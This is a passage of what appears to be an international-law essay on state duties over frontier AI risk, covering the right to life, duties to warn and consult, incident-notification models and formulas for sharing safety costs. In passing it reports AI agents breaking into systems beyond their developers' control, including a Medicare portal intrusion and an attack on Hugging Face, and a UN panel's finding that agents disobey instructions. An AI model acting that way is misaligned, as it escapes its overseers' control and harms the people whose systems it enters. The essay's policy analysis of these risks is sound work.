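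Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects everyone from arbitrary deprivation of life. It forbids a state's own agents to kill unlawfully and obliges the state to protect people from others. Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the duty to protect, because human rights law places no direct obligations on private companies. As with due diligence, the host state would breach this duty through its own failure to regulate.

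The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, explained the duty in General Comment 36 in 2018. States must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations" that can cause death, and they can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The Committee's examples include industrial accidents, gun violence and life-threatening diseases. It also endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. General comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice gives the Committee's interpretations great weight.

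"Reasonably foreseeable" is a more demanding test than "not zero", and the case law supports a duty to regulate less strongly than Druzin and colleagues suggest. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required "a real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. Druzin and colleagues argue that courts have since moved towards precaution, and they cite judgments about dangerous activities whose threat to life had not yet materialised. In two of these cases, however, the disaster had already happened. Methane exploded at a Turkish rubbish tip and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger, and water from a Russian reservoir flooded nearby homes.

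In *Daniel Billy v Australia*, the Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas posed to islanders over the next 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect or relocate people. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to act on AI. One reply is that relocation would not protect people from extinction, so the time to act may run out long before the harm arrives.

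The closest case on low-probability catastrophe is *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997). People living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence, and the European Court of Human Rights held that they had not shown a specific and imminent danger. The dispute concerned their access to a court, not the right to life, but it suggests how judges may treat an unlikely disaster.

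Scholars have barely begun to apply the right to life to AI. In an introduction to a group of articles on the subject in *Agora*, Sancin (2024) found no in-depth research on how the two interact. The articles cover autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, spaceflight and supply chains, but not extinction.

An engineered pandemic would be easier to bring within General Comment 36 than extinction would. Disease is already on the Committee's list, and a government can test whether a model helps people make pathogens. If its own testers reported that a model did, the threat would be foreseeable in the ordinary sense. The government would then have to put in place what the European Court requires for other dangerous activities, including licensing, supervision and practical safety measures. It would have some freedom to choose the means, so a fairly light system of rules might comply. Druzin and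 colleagues' complaint that no regulation confronts the danger is also out of date, since California's law, for example, covers the risk of a model evading its developer's control.

### People outside the state's jurisdiction

Each party to the Covenant promises to protect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The International Court of Justice reads this to include people abroad over whom the state exercises jurisdiction, such as the inhabitants of territory it occupies. A patient in an Australian hospital is not under American jurisdiction in this sense, even if an American company's agent shuts the hospital down.

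The Human Rights Committee goes further in General Comment 36 on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which says that states must also regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people elsewhere. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights declined to follow in 2024, in a case that young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other states over their emissions. It held that those states had no jurisdiction over the applicants for that purpose. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory.

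This obstacle matters least for human extinction, the danger that Druzin and colleagues write about, because extinction would kill everyone in the host state too. The United States owes the duty to its own population of about 340 million, and measures that protected them from extinction would also protect everyone else. The obstacle is greatest for harms that fall mainly on foreigners, such as an attack on another country's hospitals.

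China presents a different difficulty because it has signed but not ratified the Covenant. Druzin and colleagues would reply that the right to life is also customary law. Customary status is widely accepted for the ban on arbitrary killing, but less clear for a detailed duty to regulate uncertain risks.

### Eighty million expected deaths

People who worry about extinction often reason by expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people gives 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Druzin and colleagues do not do this calculation, but they argue similarly that the magnitude of the harm makes the risk worth acting on even if its probability is unclear.

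Courts do not compare hazards by expected deaths. Suppose one hazard has an 80 per cent chance of killing 100 people and another has a one in 100 million chance of killing everyone. Each has an expected toll of 80 deaths. A court would probably hold that a government that ignored the first had failed to protect life, but it would dismiss the second as too remote.

There are sensible reasons for the difference. Judges decide whether a government behaved properly given what it knew or should have known, and both sides must be able to contest the evidence. If nobody can test the probability of a catastrophe, a judge cannot reliably calculate the expected deaths. How many lives a measure must be expected to save to justify its cost is also a political choice, and the European Court leaves much of it to governments.

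The due diligence standard becomes stricter as the probability and severity of harm increase, but the International Court of Justice does not assign numbers to them. In American negligence law, a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, though courts rarely put numbers into this formula.

Expected value also gives unstable answers when the probability is very small. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths, and 10 per cent implies 800 million. Even one in a million implies 8,000, enough to justify considerable expense, and counting 800 billion people who might otherwise be born in the future adds another 800,000. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can then demand action, however weak the evidence. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging",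 after an imaginary thief who has no weapon but threatens astronomical harm unless the victim hands over a wallet.

AI might also prevent an extinction, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic, and a one in a million chance of that would cancel an equal chance that AI causes one. A legal threshold such as plausible indications of risk avoids these puzzles by excluding speculative dangers at the start. The expert estimates are not tiny, however. People take a 1 per cent chance of death seriously in surgery, and a government that believed that figure for AI could not dismiss the risk as too small to matter.

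### Whether precaution also counts against delay

Critics of regulation argue that the benefits of AI are concrete, while the risk of extinction is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis would postpone rules against existential risk until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of an American technology think tank, warn that precautionary policies would slow growth and social progress. They can draw on Cass Sunstein, who criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle for "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", since every course of action carries risk.

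Delaying AI could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would soon prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. In terms of expected deaths, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Nobody can measure the deaths AI would prevent or the reduction in extinction risk well enough to show whether a delay would be worthwhile.

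International law treats technical progress as a benefit as well as a danger. Schwamborn (2024) argues in *The Responsibility to and for Progress in International Law* that states are responsible both for enabling progress and for managing its consequences. In the nineteenth century, governments opened their economies to the railways while regulating steam engines and liability for accidents. The right to life can also favour AI, and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to improve health and limit disease outbreaks.

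Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15's call for cost-effective measures is a requirement to choose the cheapest way to reach a safety goal, not to prove that the goal is worth more than it costs. They also point out that Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety against these risks.

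This answers McGinnis's call to wait, because a delayed medicine can still arrive, while extinction is permanent. It is a weaker defence of a long halt, because deaths caused by the delay would also be permanent. If AI could prevent other catastrophes, Sunstein's exception would also support developing it. The reply best supports measures that reduce the danger without much delay, such as tests before release, confinement of agents during evaluation and a reliable means of shutdown.

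### Comparison with the common concern route

For people in the United States, a claim based on the right to life involves fewer contested steps than one based on common concern. The government has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so nobody has to establish a new rule or win a vote in the General Assembly. A claimant would have to show that the threat is reasonably foreseeable and that existing safeguards are inadequate. The precautionary principle would help but is not essential. A claim based on common concern would first require states to recognise the danger as shared. That recognition creates no duty by itself, so a claimant would still have to show that the duty of prevention covers AI.

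For people abroad, the duty of prevention has the advantage over the right to life. It is disputed whether they fall within the host state's jurisdiction for the purposes of the right to life, while the duty of prevention exists to protect other states and therefore the people who live in them. Common concern would give those states a recognised interest in the host state's rules, and would treat China and the United States alike regardless of which treaties they have ratified.

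The routes could also support each other. A government that had voted to call AI-enabled pandemics a common concern would find it hard to argue later that such a pandemic was unforeseeable.

Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. But neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and American courts do not enforce the Covenant directly. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life in 2019 when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. A similar claim over AI might succeed there, but few of the developers whose models cause the most concern are under Dutch jurisdiction.

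## Duties to cooperate and share information

If a host state regulated its AI developers carefully but told other governments nothing about the dangers it had found, those governments could not prepare their hospitals, repair their software or object in time. The duty to cooperate obliges states to work with each other in good faith. In disputes over rivers, roads and nuclear plants, courts have interpreted it to include assessing whether an activity may cause harm abroad, notifying the states at risk, consulting them, exchanging data and negotiating.

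### Consultation without a veto

In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, through a power station, and to replace it with the same quantity from another river before the stream reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. An arbitral tribunal rejected this argument in 1957 because a rule requiring consent would give one state a veto over another's use of its own territory. But France had to consult Spain and take reasonable account of Spanish interests. According to the tribunal, a state can breach such a duty by breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

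The International Court of Justice takes the same approach. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* it said that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not when a party insists on its own position without contemplating any change. In *Pulp Mills* it held that once the period for negotiation had ended without agreement, Uruguay could go ahead with construction at its own risk. States can accept a stronger duty. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court found that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as hold them. It relied on the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no treaty on AI has similar wording.

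The Court's 2025 climate opinion left states free to choose how they cooperate. Even a state outside the climate treaties may meet its customary duty if it works with the parties in an equivalent way. But the Court said states may not use this freedom as an excuse for failing to cooperate, or present their efforts as purely voluntary and therefore beyond scrutiny. If a similar duty covered AI, a government could not avoid scrutiny by pointing out that its testing agreements were voluntary.

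### Applying the parts to AI

The International Court of Justice held in 2015 that a state must find out whether a project risks significant harm across its border. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state. Costa Rica had breached the duty to assess by building a road along the San Juan river, on its border with Nicaragua, without first studying the possible effects on the river. The court found this breach even though Nicaragua did not prove significant harm. AI developers already test models for hacking ability and for the help they give to weapon makers. An assessment of cross-border effects would also cover who abroad could be harmed by a model. It might include checking whether the model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English, or whether an agent under test could reach foreign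 networks.

If tests show that a model gives real help to someone designing a pathogen, the host state should give the states at risk timely notice, with the technical information it has, under the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on prevention. It should then delay its decision on the project for up to six months while they reply. Both rules are awkward to apply to AI. Unlike a dam, which threatens the valley below it, a model that helps make pathogens threatens every country, so the notice would have to go to all of them or to a central body. Developers often release a new model in less than six months, and the American executive order of June 2026 provides for only 30 days of voluntary access. A workable period for AI would probably be a few weeks.

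Consulting other states before a release would not give them a veto, for the reason the Lake Lanoux tribunal gave. Consultation is more valuable when the developer cannot reverse the release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still add safeguards or withdraw the model after a foreign government objects. Prior consultation therefore makes most sense when a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that has shown dangerous capabilities. For other releases, notice might be enough.

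Of these duties, the duty to warn a state whose systems an AI agent has entered has the firmest legal basis, since it can rest on the *Corfu Channel* rule. The Commission's draft articles also call for notice of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means available. However, the company usually knows first. After the Medicare portal intrusion, OpenAI had the facts and the US government did not. A government that wants to be able to warn others therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report to it.

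The duty to exchange data would cover methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, confining an agent during a test and scoring the results. Courts can order governments to exchange information. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, across the Irish Sea, that would make reactor fuel from plutonium. The tribunal declined to stop the plant, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information on the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution. The legal basis is weaker for AI, since neither the 2025 climate opinion nor the UN Charter specifies which test results a government must hand over.

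The duty to negotiate would apply to matters that need agreement in advance, such as what counts as a dangerous capability and how quickly a state must report it. A government can refuse to create a global AI agency, as the United States does, without acting in bad faith. If the duty applies, a government that also refused to discuss any other arrangement would come closer to breaching it.

### Reactors and outbreaks

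Governments have written detailed notification duties for other dangers that cross borders, including nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers had set off radiation alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

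The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents at reactors and other listed facilities that cause, or may cause, a cross-border release of radioactive material that could affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the states at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the available data on the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures. Each party must keep a contact point open at all hours. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may choose to report them.

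The weak point of the duty to notify is that the state responsible for a release decides whether it could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals and named Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, as the probable source, but Russia denied it. Russia could also have argued that it had nothing to notify even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, because the doses in Europe were harmless.

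The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs the reporting of disease outbreaks, limit a government's discretion over what to report. A government must always report a few listed diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. For other events, it must assess whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread internationally and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO may also ask a government to verify unofficial reports, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

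China missed that deadline at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked Beijing for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the genome became public only when a team of scientists released it on 11 January. China maintains that it acted promptly. The regulations provide no penalty for late reporting.

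Reporting a danger can also harm the state that reports it. In November 2021 South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If the United States announced that an American company's model had a dangerous capability, other countries might similarly ban that company's products. An AI agreement would therefore need to protect states that report honestly, for example with a promise to consult them before imposing restrictions.

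The health regulations are the better model for deciding what to report, because a short list of questions leaves less discretion to a government that may be embarrassed by the incident. A list for AI might cover whether the model could help cause mass casualties, whether it acted outside its developer's control, and whether it reached systems abroad. The nuclear convention is the better model for whom to tell after an intrusion, because it lets a government notify the affected state directly. Relying only on a central body is risky because states can leave it, as the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

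Physical evidence helped expose both the Chernobyl disaster and the Covid-19 pandemic. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout, and laboratories everywhere could identify the virus. But to learn of a dangerous AI capability, other governments would have to rely on the developer's records, the host state's inspectors and employees who speak out.

### What a state may withhold

The International Law Commission's draft articles allow a state to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as the circumstances allow. A state that refuses to share information must normally give reasons. In 2005, France declined to send Djibouti a judicial file because it contained intelligence documents. The International Court of Justice accepted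 that a treaty between the two states allowed this, but found France in breach for not giving Djibouti its reasons.

In a dispute over the Sellafield plant, Ireland asked for the full text of two consultants' reports on the economic case for the plant, from which Britain had removed commercially confidential figures. An arbitral tribunal rejected the request in 2003 because the treaty covered information about the state of the sea and the missing figures did not qualify. An AI agreement that gave access only to "safety" information would invite the same argument over what counts, since the amount of computation behind a model is both a commercial secret and an indication of what the model can do. The parties would do better to list the specific information to be shared.

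National security is a harder limit on sharing, because the government that holds a test result may want the capability for itself. If a test showed that a model could break into power stations, the state might see an advantage in staying silent. International law gives states considerable room to withhold such information, but the exception protects only the sensitive details. A host state could keep the technique secret and still tell a neighbour that someone had broken into the neighbour's power grid.

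Some information is dangerous to share. In 2011 two teams of scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its advice in 2012 after the teams revised their papers. Officials had looked for a way to give the details only to people who needed them, but could not set one up quickly. Sharing AI test results raises the same problem. A full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen is partly a set of instructions. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's, and a report of an unpatched software flaw is useful to thieves.

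Much else is safe to share, at least among governments. A host state could say that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, name the kind of danger and describe the safeguards the developer had added. Institutes could exchange the design of a biology test without its most sensitive questions and answers. They could also share what they learn about confining agents, which helps everyone and reveals little about any one model. A state whose systems an agent has entered needs more detail, including the times, network addresses and commands the agent used, so that it can search its other systems. Most of that could become public once the owner has repaired the flaw that let the agent in.

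Even a bare statement that a model is dangerous can help spies choose which model to steal. This is a reason to secure the model before warning anyone and to warn governments before the public, but not to leave other states uninformed for months.

### Reports, institutes and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, is the oldest of the international arrangements. Its experts summarise published research, so it spreads knowledge widely but cannot disclose what companies keep private. No government has to supply anything to it.

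National AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, share some evaluation methods through an international network. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint tests, including a 2025 test of AI agents in several languages. This is close to what a duty to share methods would require, but the network is not based on a treaty, members can leave at will, and China does not belong.

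The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, the panel's first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027.

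The panel found that capabilities are advancing faster than scientists can understand them or governments can adapt. Policymakers who wait for full evidence may act too late. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel concluded that nothing in current science guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. The panel also reported a lack of reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems. It published these findings shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

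Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Raw test data would help such a country very little, so a useful notice would have to explain what the results mean and what to do about them. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN panel's description of evaluation methods as underdeveloped and of the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". If testers cannot yet measure a capability consistently, a treaty threshold based on their measurements will produce disputes.

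The panel has no regulatory power, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, and it cannot demand a company's test results. The Global Dialogue gives governments a place to talk but does not oblige them to disclose anything. The UN report may still make it harder for a state to plead ignorance when others question its due diligence. At the launch, Guterres said that "we can no longer say we did not know". That is a fair legal point about the general danger from agents, but it does not show that a government knew of any particular model or flaw.

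The European Union requires companies to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines, such as two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules do not bind foreign governments. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement, but does not require it to do so.

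### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, named Bessent and He as the leaders of the dialogue and said its first session had taken place during the September talks.

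The U.S. and Chinese governments published separate statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both. The American one refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The terms seem to mean the same thing, but neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. If an incident must threaten national security to count, an intrusion like the one in Australia might not.

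In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, after a summit in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. Even so, this was a change from September, when Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

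The United States and China had promised another exchange by the end of November. The formal session, led by Bessent and He, was separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which was meant to advance the dialogue. United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November. No public account appears to confirm that it took place, and neither side appears to have published results. The two governments may well have kept their promise privately, but other states cannot tell whether they did.

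Whether the September agreement legally binds the two states depends on their intention. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement, because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted. In 1978 it declined to read a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers as a commitment to go to court. The American and Chinese texts are separate summaries, with no signatures and no terms for running the channel, so they look more like a political promise. The understanding between Trump and Xi that people must stay involved in military decisions made with AI is weaker still, since, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

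The United States has accepted a binding duty to share information about dangerous incidents before. In 1971, it and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. They were bitter rivals, but each had an interest in not mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The United States and China have the same interest if an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese military network by mistake, or a Chinese one breaks into an American network.

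An alert system also has to work when relations are strained. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Lim and Kok name mistrust as a main obstacle to the new channel, and each side has some grounds for it. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and foreign researchers suspect that state hackers benefit. American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. The two governments could start with alerts that describe what happened and which systems it affected, but omit the underlying flaw until the owner has repaired it.

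### Which arrangements would satisfy a duty

A state can use a voluntary arrangement to help perform a legal duty, as the Court's remarks on states outside the climate treaties show. The table therefore separates whom each arrangement binds from what a state could achieve through it.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Part of the duty a state could perform through it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | Sharing knowledge that is already public |
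| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody | Sharing evaluation methods with other members |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No state has to disclose anything | General scientific exchange and discussion |
| EU incident reporting | Companies with models on the EU market | Collecting the facts needed for a warning |
| US–China channel | Probably neither state, in law | Warning and some exchange, between those two |

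Of the arrangements listed, only the EU's rules are clearly binding, and they would satisfy a duty to warn another state only if the Commission passed the information on. The US–China channel could satisfy that duty, but only between those two states. If an American AI agent entered the computer systems of a Chinese ministry and a Kenyan hospital, the United States would still have to warn Kenya directly after alerting Beijing, on the principle of the *Corfu Channel* case, once US officials knew of a serious danger.

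Nothing in the table provides for assessing cross-border effects or consulting other states before a release. Developers assess their models, and some governments see the results, but no arrangement includes the states that might be harmed. Membership of the network and attendance in Geneva would be useful evidence that a government took cooperation seriously, but would not excuse it for failing to warn other states of a specific danger it knew about.

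Recognising frontier AI risk as a common concern might gradually turn these voluntary exchanges into custom, by the route that Ahmad and Bogdanova describe, but governments can prevent that by stating each time that they accept no legal obligation. The most direct way to create a duty would be a short treaty. Each party would have to warn any state, member or not, within a fixed number of hours of learning that an AI agent had entered that state's systems. The treaty would not require anyone to reveal weights, training methods or test questions, and would need no new agency. It would work only if each party also required its companies to report intrusions to its government.

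## Dividing responsibilities between AI-leading and other states

The United States could fairly easily meet a duty to warn other states of AI intrusions within hours, because it has agencies that could receive a company's report and pass it on. Malawi, which hosts no frontier developer, would seldom have anything to report, but it might lack the staff to act on a warning from abroad. Environmental treaties address such differences with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but carry different burdens according to their contribution to the problem and their capability. No treaty appears to apply the principle to AI.

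### Contribution, capability and need

One state may owe more than another because it did more to cause a problem, or because it has more money and skill to solve it. A poor or exposed state may deserve lighter duties or outside help. In climate policy, these grounds often support the same division of duties. Britain industrialised early, is rich and can afford sea walls, while Tuvalu has emitted almost nothing, is poor and may lose much of its land. But Singapore is rich and accounts for a tiny share of past emissions, and Russia has emitted a great deal but has a much smaller economy than the United States.

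Governments care whether responsibility is based on contribution or capability, because only contribution implies blame. In Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, developed countries acknowledged a special responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". The United States recorded at the time that it accepted a special leadership role because of its wealth and expertise, but not that the principle created any obligation or liability. It would probably take the same view of AI.

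### From fixed lists to national circumstances

In the UNFCCC, governments divided responsibilities among groups of states, some of them listed by name. Every party had to develop national climate programmes and report on them. The countries in Annex I, meaning the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe, also had to adopt policies to limit their emissions. The countries in Annex II, which left out the former communist states, had to help developing countries with the costs. In the Kyoto Protocol, governments then set numerical emissions targets for most Annex I countries.

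A list is easy to apply, because nobody has to argue about which group a country belongs to, but it goes out of date. South Korea joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1996 and never moved to Annex I. The parties can move a country only with its approval, and few countries would volunteer. China became the largest annual emitter in the 2000s without a binding target. In 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also committing developing countries to limits.

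When governments negotiated the Paris Agreement, they dropped the lists. Every party must prepare a climate plan every five years, and the plan is supposed to reflect that party's "highest possible ambition". The parties also added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the statement of the principle. Developed countries should still lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies, while developing countries may move towards such cuts over time. The old division remains stronger on finance, which developed countries must provide and other states may provide voluntarily.

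In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court says that the added words do not change the core of the principle, but recognise that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static". It describes a spectrum from rich states that have emitted a great deal and can make deep cuts to the least developed states, which have emitted little and have few means. Between them are states that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and are able to act. The Court names no country, but this last description fits China.

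The Court says that the due diligence required of states cannot differ merely because some are classed as developed and others as developing, and that a state must do more as its means grow. Limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. The Court accepts that the Paris Agreement sets no amount for finance, but says developed states must still provide it at a level that allows the parties to reach the agreement's goals.

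The Court discusses the principle as a guide to environmental law, so a state could object to paying for its past contribution to AI risk. Dividing responsibility by capability has a wider legal basis. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the killing because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. The Court limited that reasoning to the Genocide Convention, but in 2025 it cited the judgment for the general point that due diligence varies with a state's capacity to influence events.

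### What the grounds mean for AI

The AI counterpart of a large emitter is a state whose companies built the most capable models. The comparison is imperfect because carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, whereas an old model that nobody runs is harmless. The lasting contributions are published research and released model weights. AI-leading states have also contributed mostly to a danger that has not yet materialised, so they are more like a state that builds a chemical plant upstream than one that has already polluted the river.

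In another respect, the case for responsibility is stronger for AI than for climate change. AI developers have warned about the risks of their own products for years, while nineteenth-century governments did not know what burning coal would do to the climate.

Of the grounds for giving states different responsibilities, capability is the easiest to apply to AI. A state that hosts frontier developers can regulate and inspect them, and can employ people who understand the test results. A rich state without a frontier developer, such as Norway, can supply money and experts, but it cannot order a developer to stop.

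Dividing responsibilities according to need is more complicated, because a state may need both protection from AI and access to it. It may need protection because its hospitals run old software, it has few specialists or a model's safeguards work poorly in its languages. It may need access to diagnose disease or teach children. Helping with protection makes everyone safer, but helping a state obtain the technology could make others less safe, depending on what it receives.

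### Dividing a billion dollars

If states agreed to spend $1 billion a year on AI safety, they could divide the cost by share of AI computing power, national income or number of frontier developers. The money could, for example, pay for training evaluators, testing safeguards in more languages and helping poorer states recover from intrusions.

Computing power is a rough measure of a state's contribution to the risk. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. States already have a formula that takes national income into account, the scale for dividing the UN's regular budget. For 2025 to 2027, it assigns 22 per cent to the United States, the maximum for any member, and about 20 per cent to China. The number of frontier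 developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. A generous count might include five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the six that Epoch AI regards as China's leading AI firms.

| Formula | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022 | $720 million | $100 million | $180 million |
| National income, on the UN scale | $220 million | $200 million | $580 million |
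| Frontier developers, counting five American and six Chinese | $455 million | $545 million | Nothing |

The United States would pay more than three times as much under its most expensive formula as under its cheapest, and China more than five times as much. Under the UN scale, Japan would pay about $69 million, South Korea about $23 million and the Netherlands about $13 million. The UN caps each least developed country's share at 0.01 per cent, which would be $100,000.

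Even the figure for computing power depends on what negotiators decide to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. That would halve China's bill to about $50 million. An older Epoch AI measure, based on the performance of computing clusters in May 2025, put China at 15 per cent, or $150 million. American cloud companies also build data centres abroad, so a formula based on location rather than ownership would shift part of the US bill to the countries that host them.

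A charge on computing power would also give states a reason to hide how much they have. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which suggests the charge would be hard to verify. China would also pay less partly because American export controls limit how many chips it can buy.

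Counting developers is the worst of the formulas. It gives a large company and a start-up equal weight, and two companies could reduce their country's bill by merging. Epoch AI estimates that the six Chinese firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet China would pay more than the United States. A stricter count, limited to the companies with the best models, might leave the United States paying the whole billion.

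National income is much easier to measure, but it doesn't reflect who creates the danger. Under an income formula, Japan would pay more than a hundred times as much as Malawi, although neither is on the list of developers. States could combine the two formulas. If they split half the bill according to computing power and half according to income, the United States would pay $470 million, China $150 million and everyone else $380 million.

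Governments have also raised money by charging companies directly for an activity. Since 1978, an international fund that compensates victims of oil spills from tankers has collected its money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. A similar charge on companies that buy AI chips in bulk would apply to developers and cloud providers without governments having to decide which countries are rich.

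### Where the climate pattern breaks down

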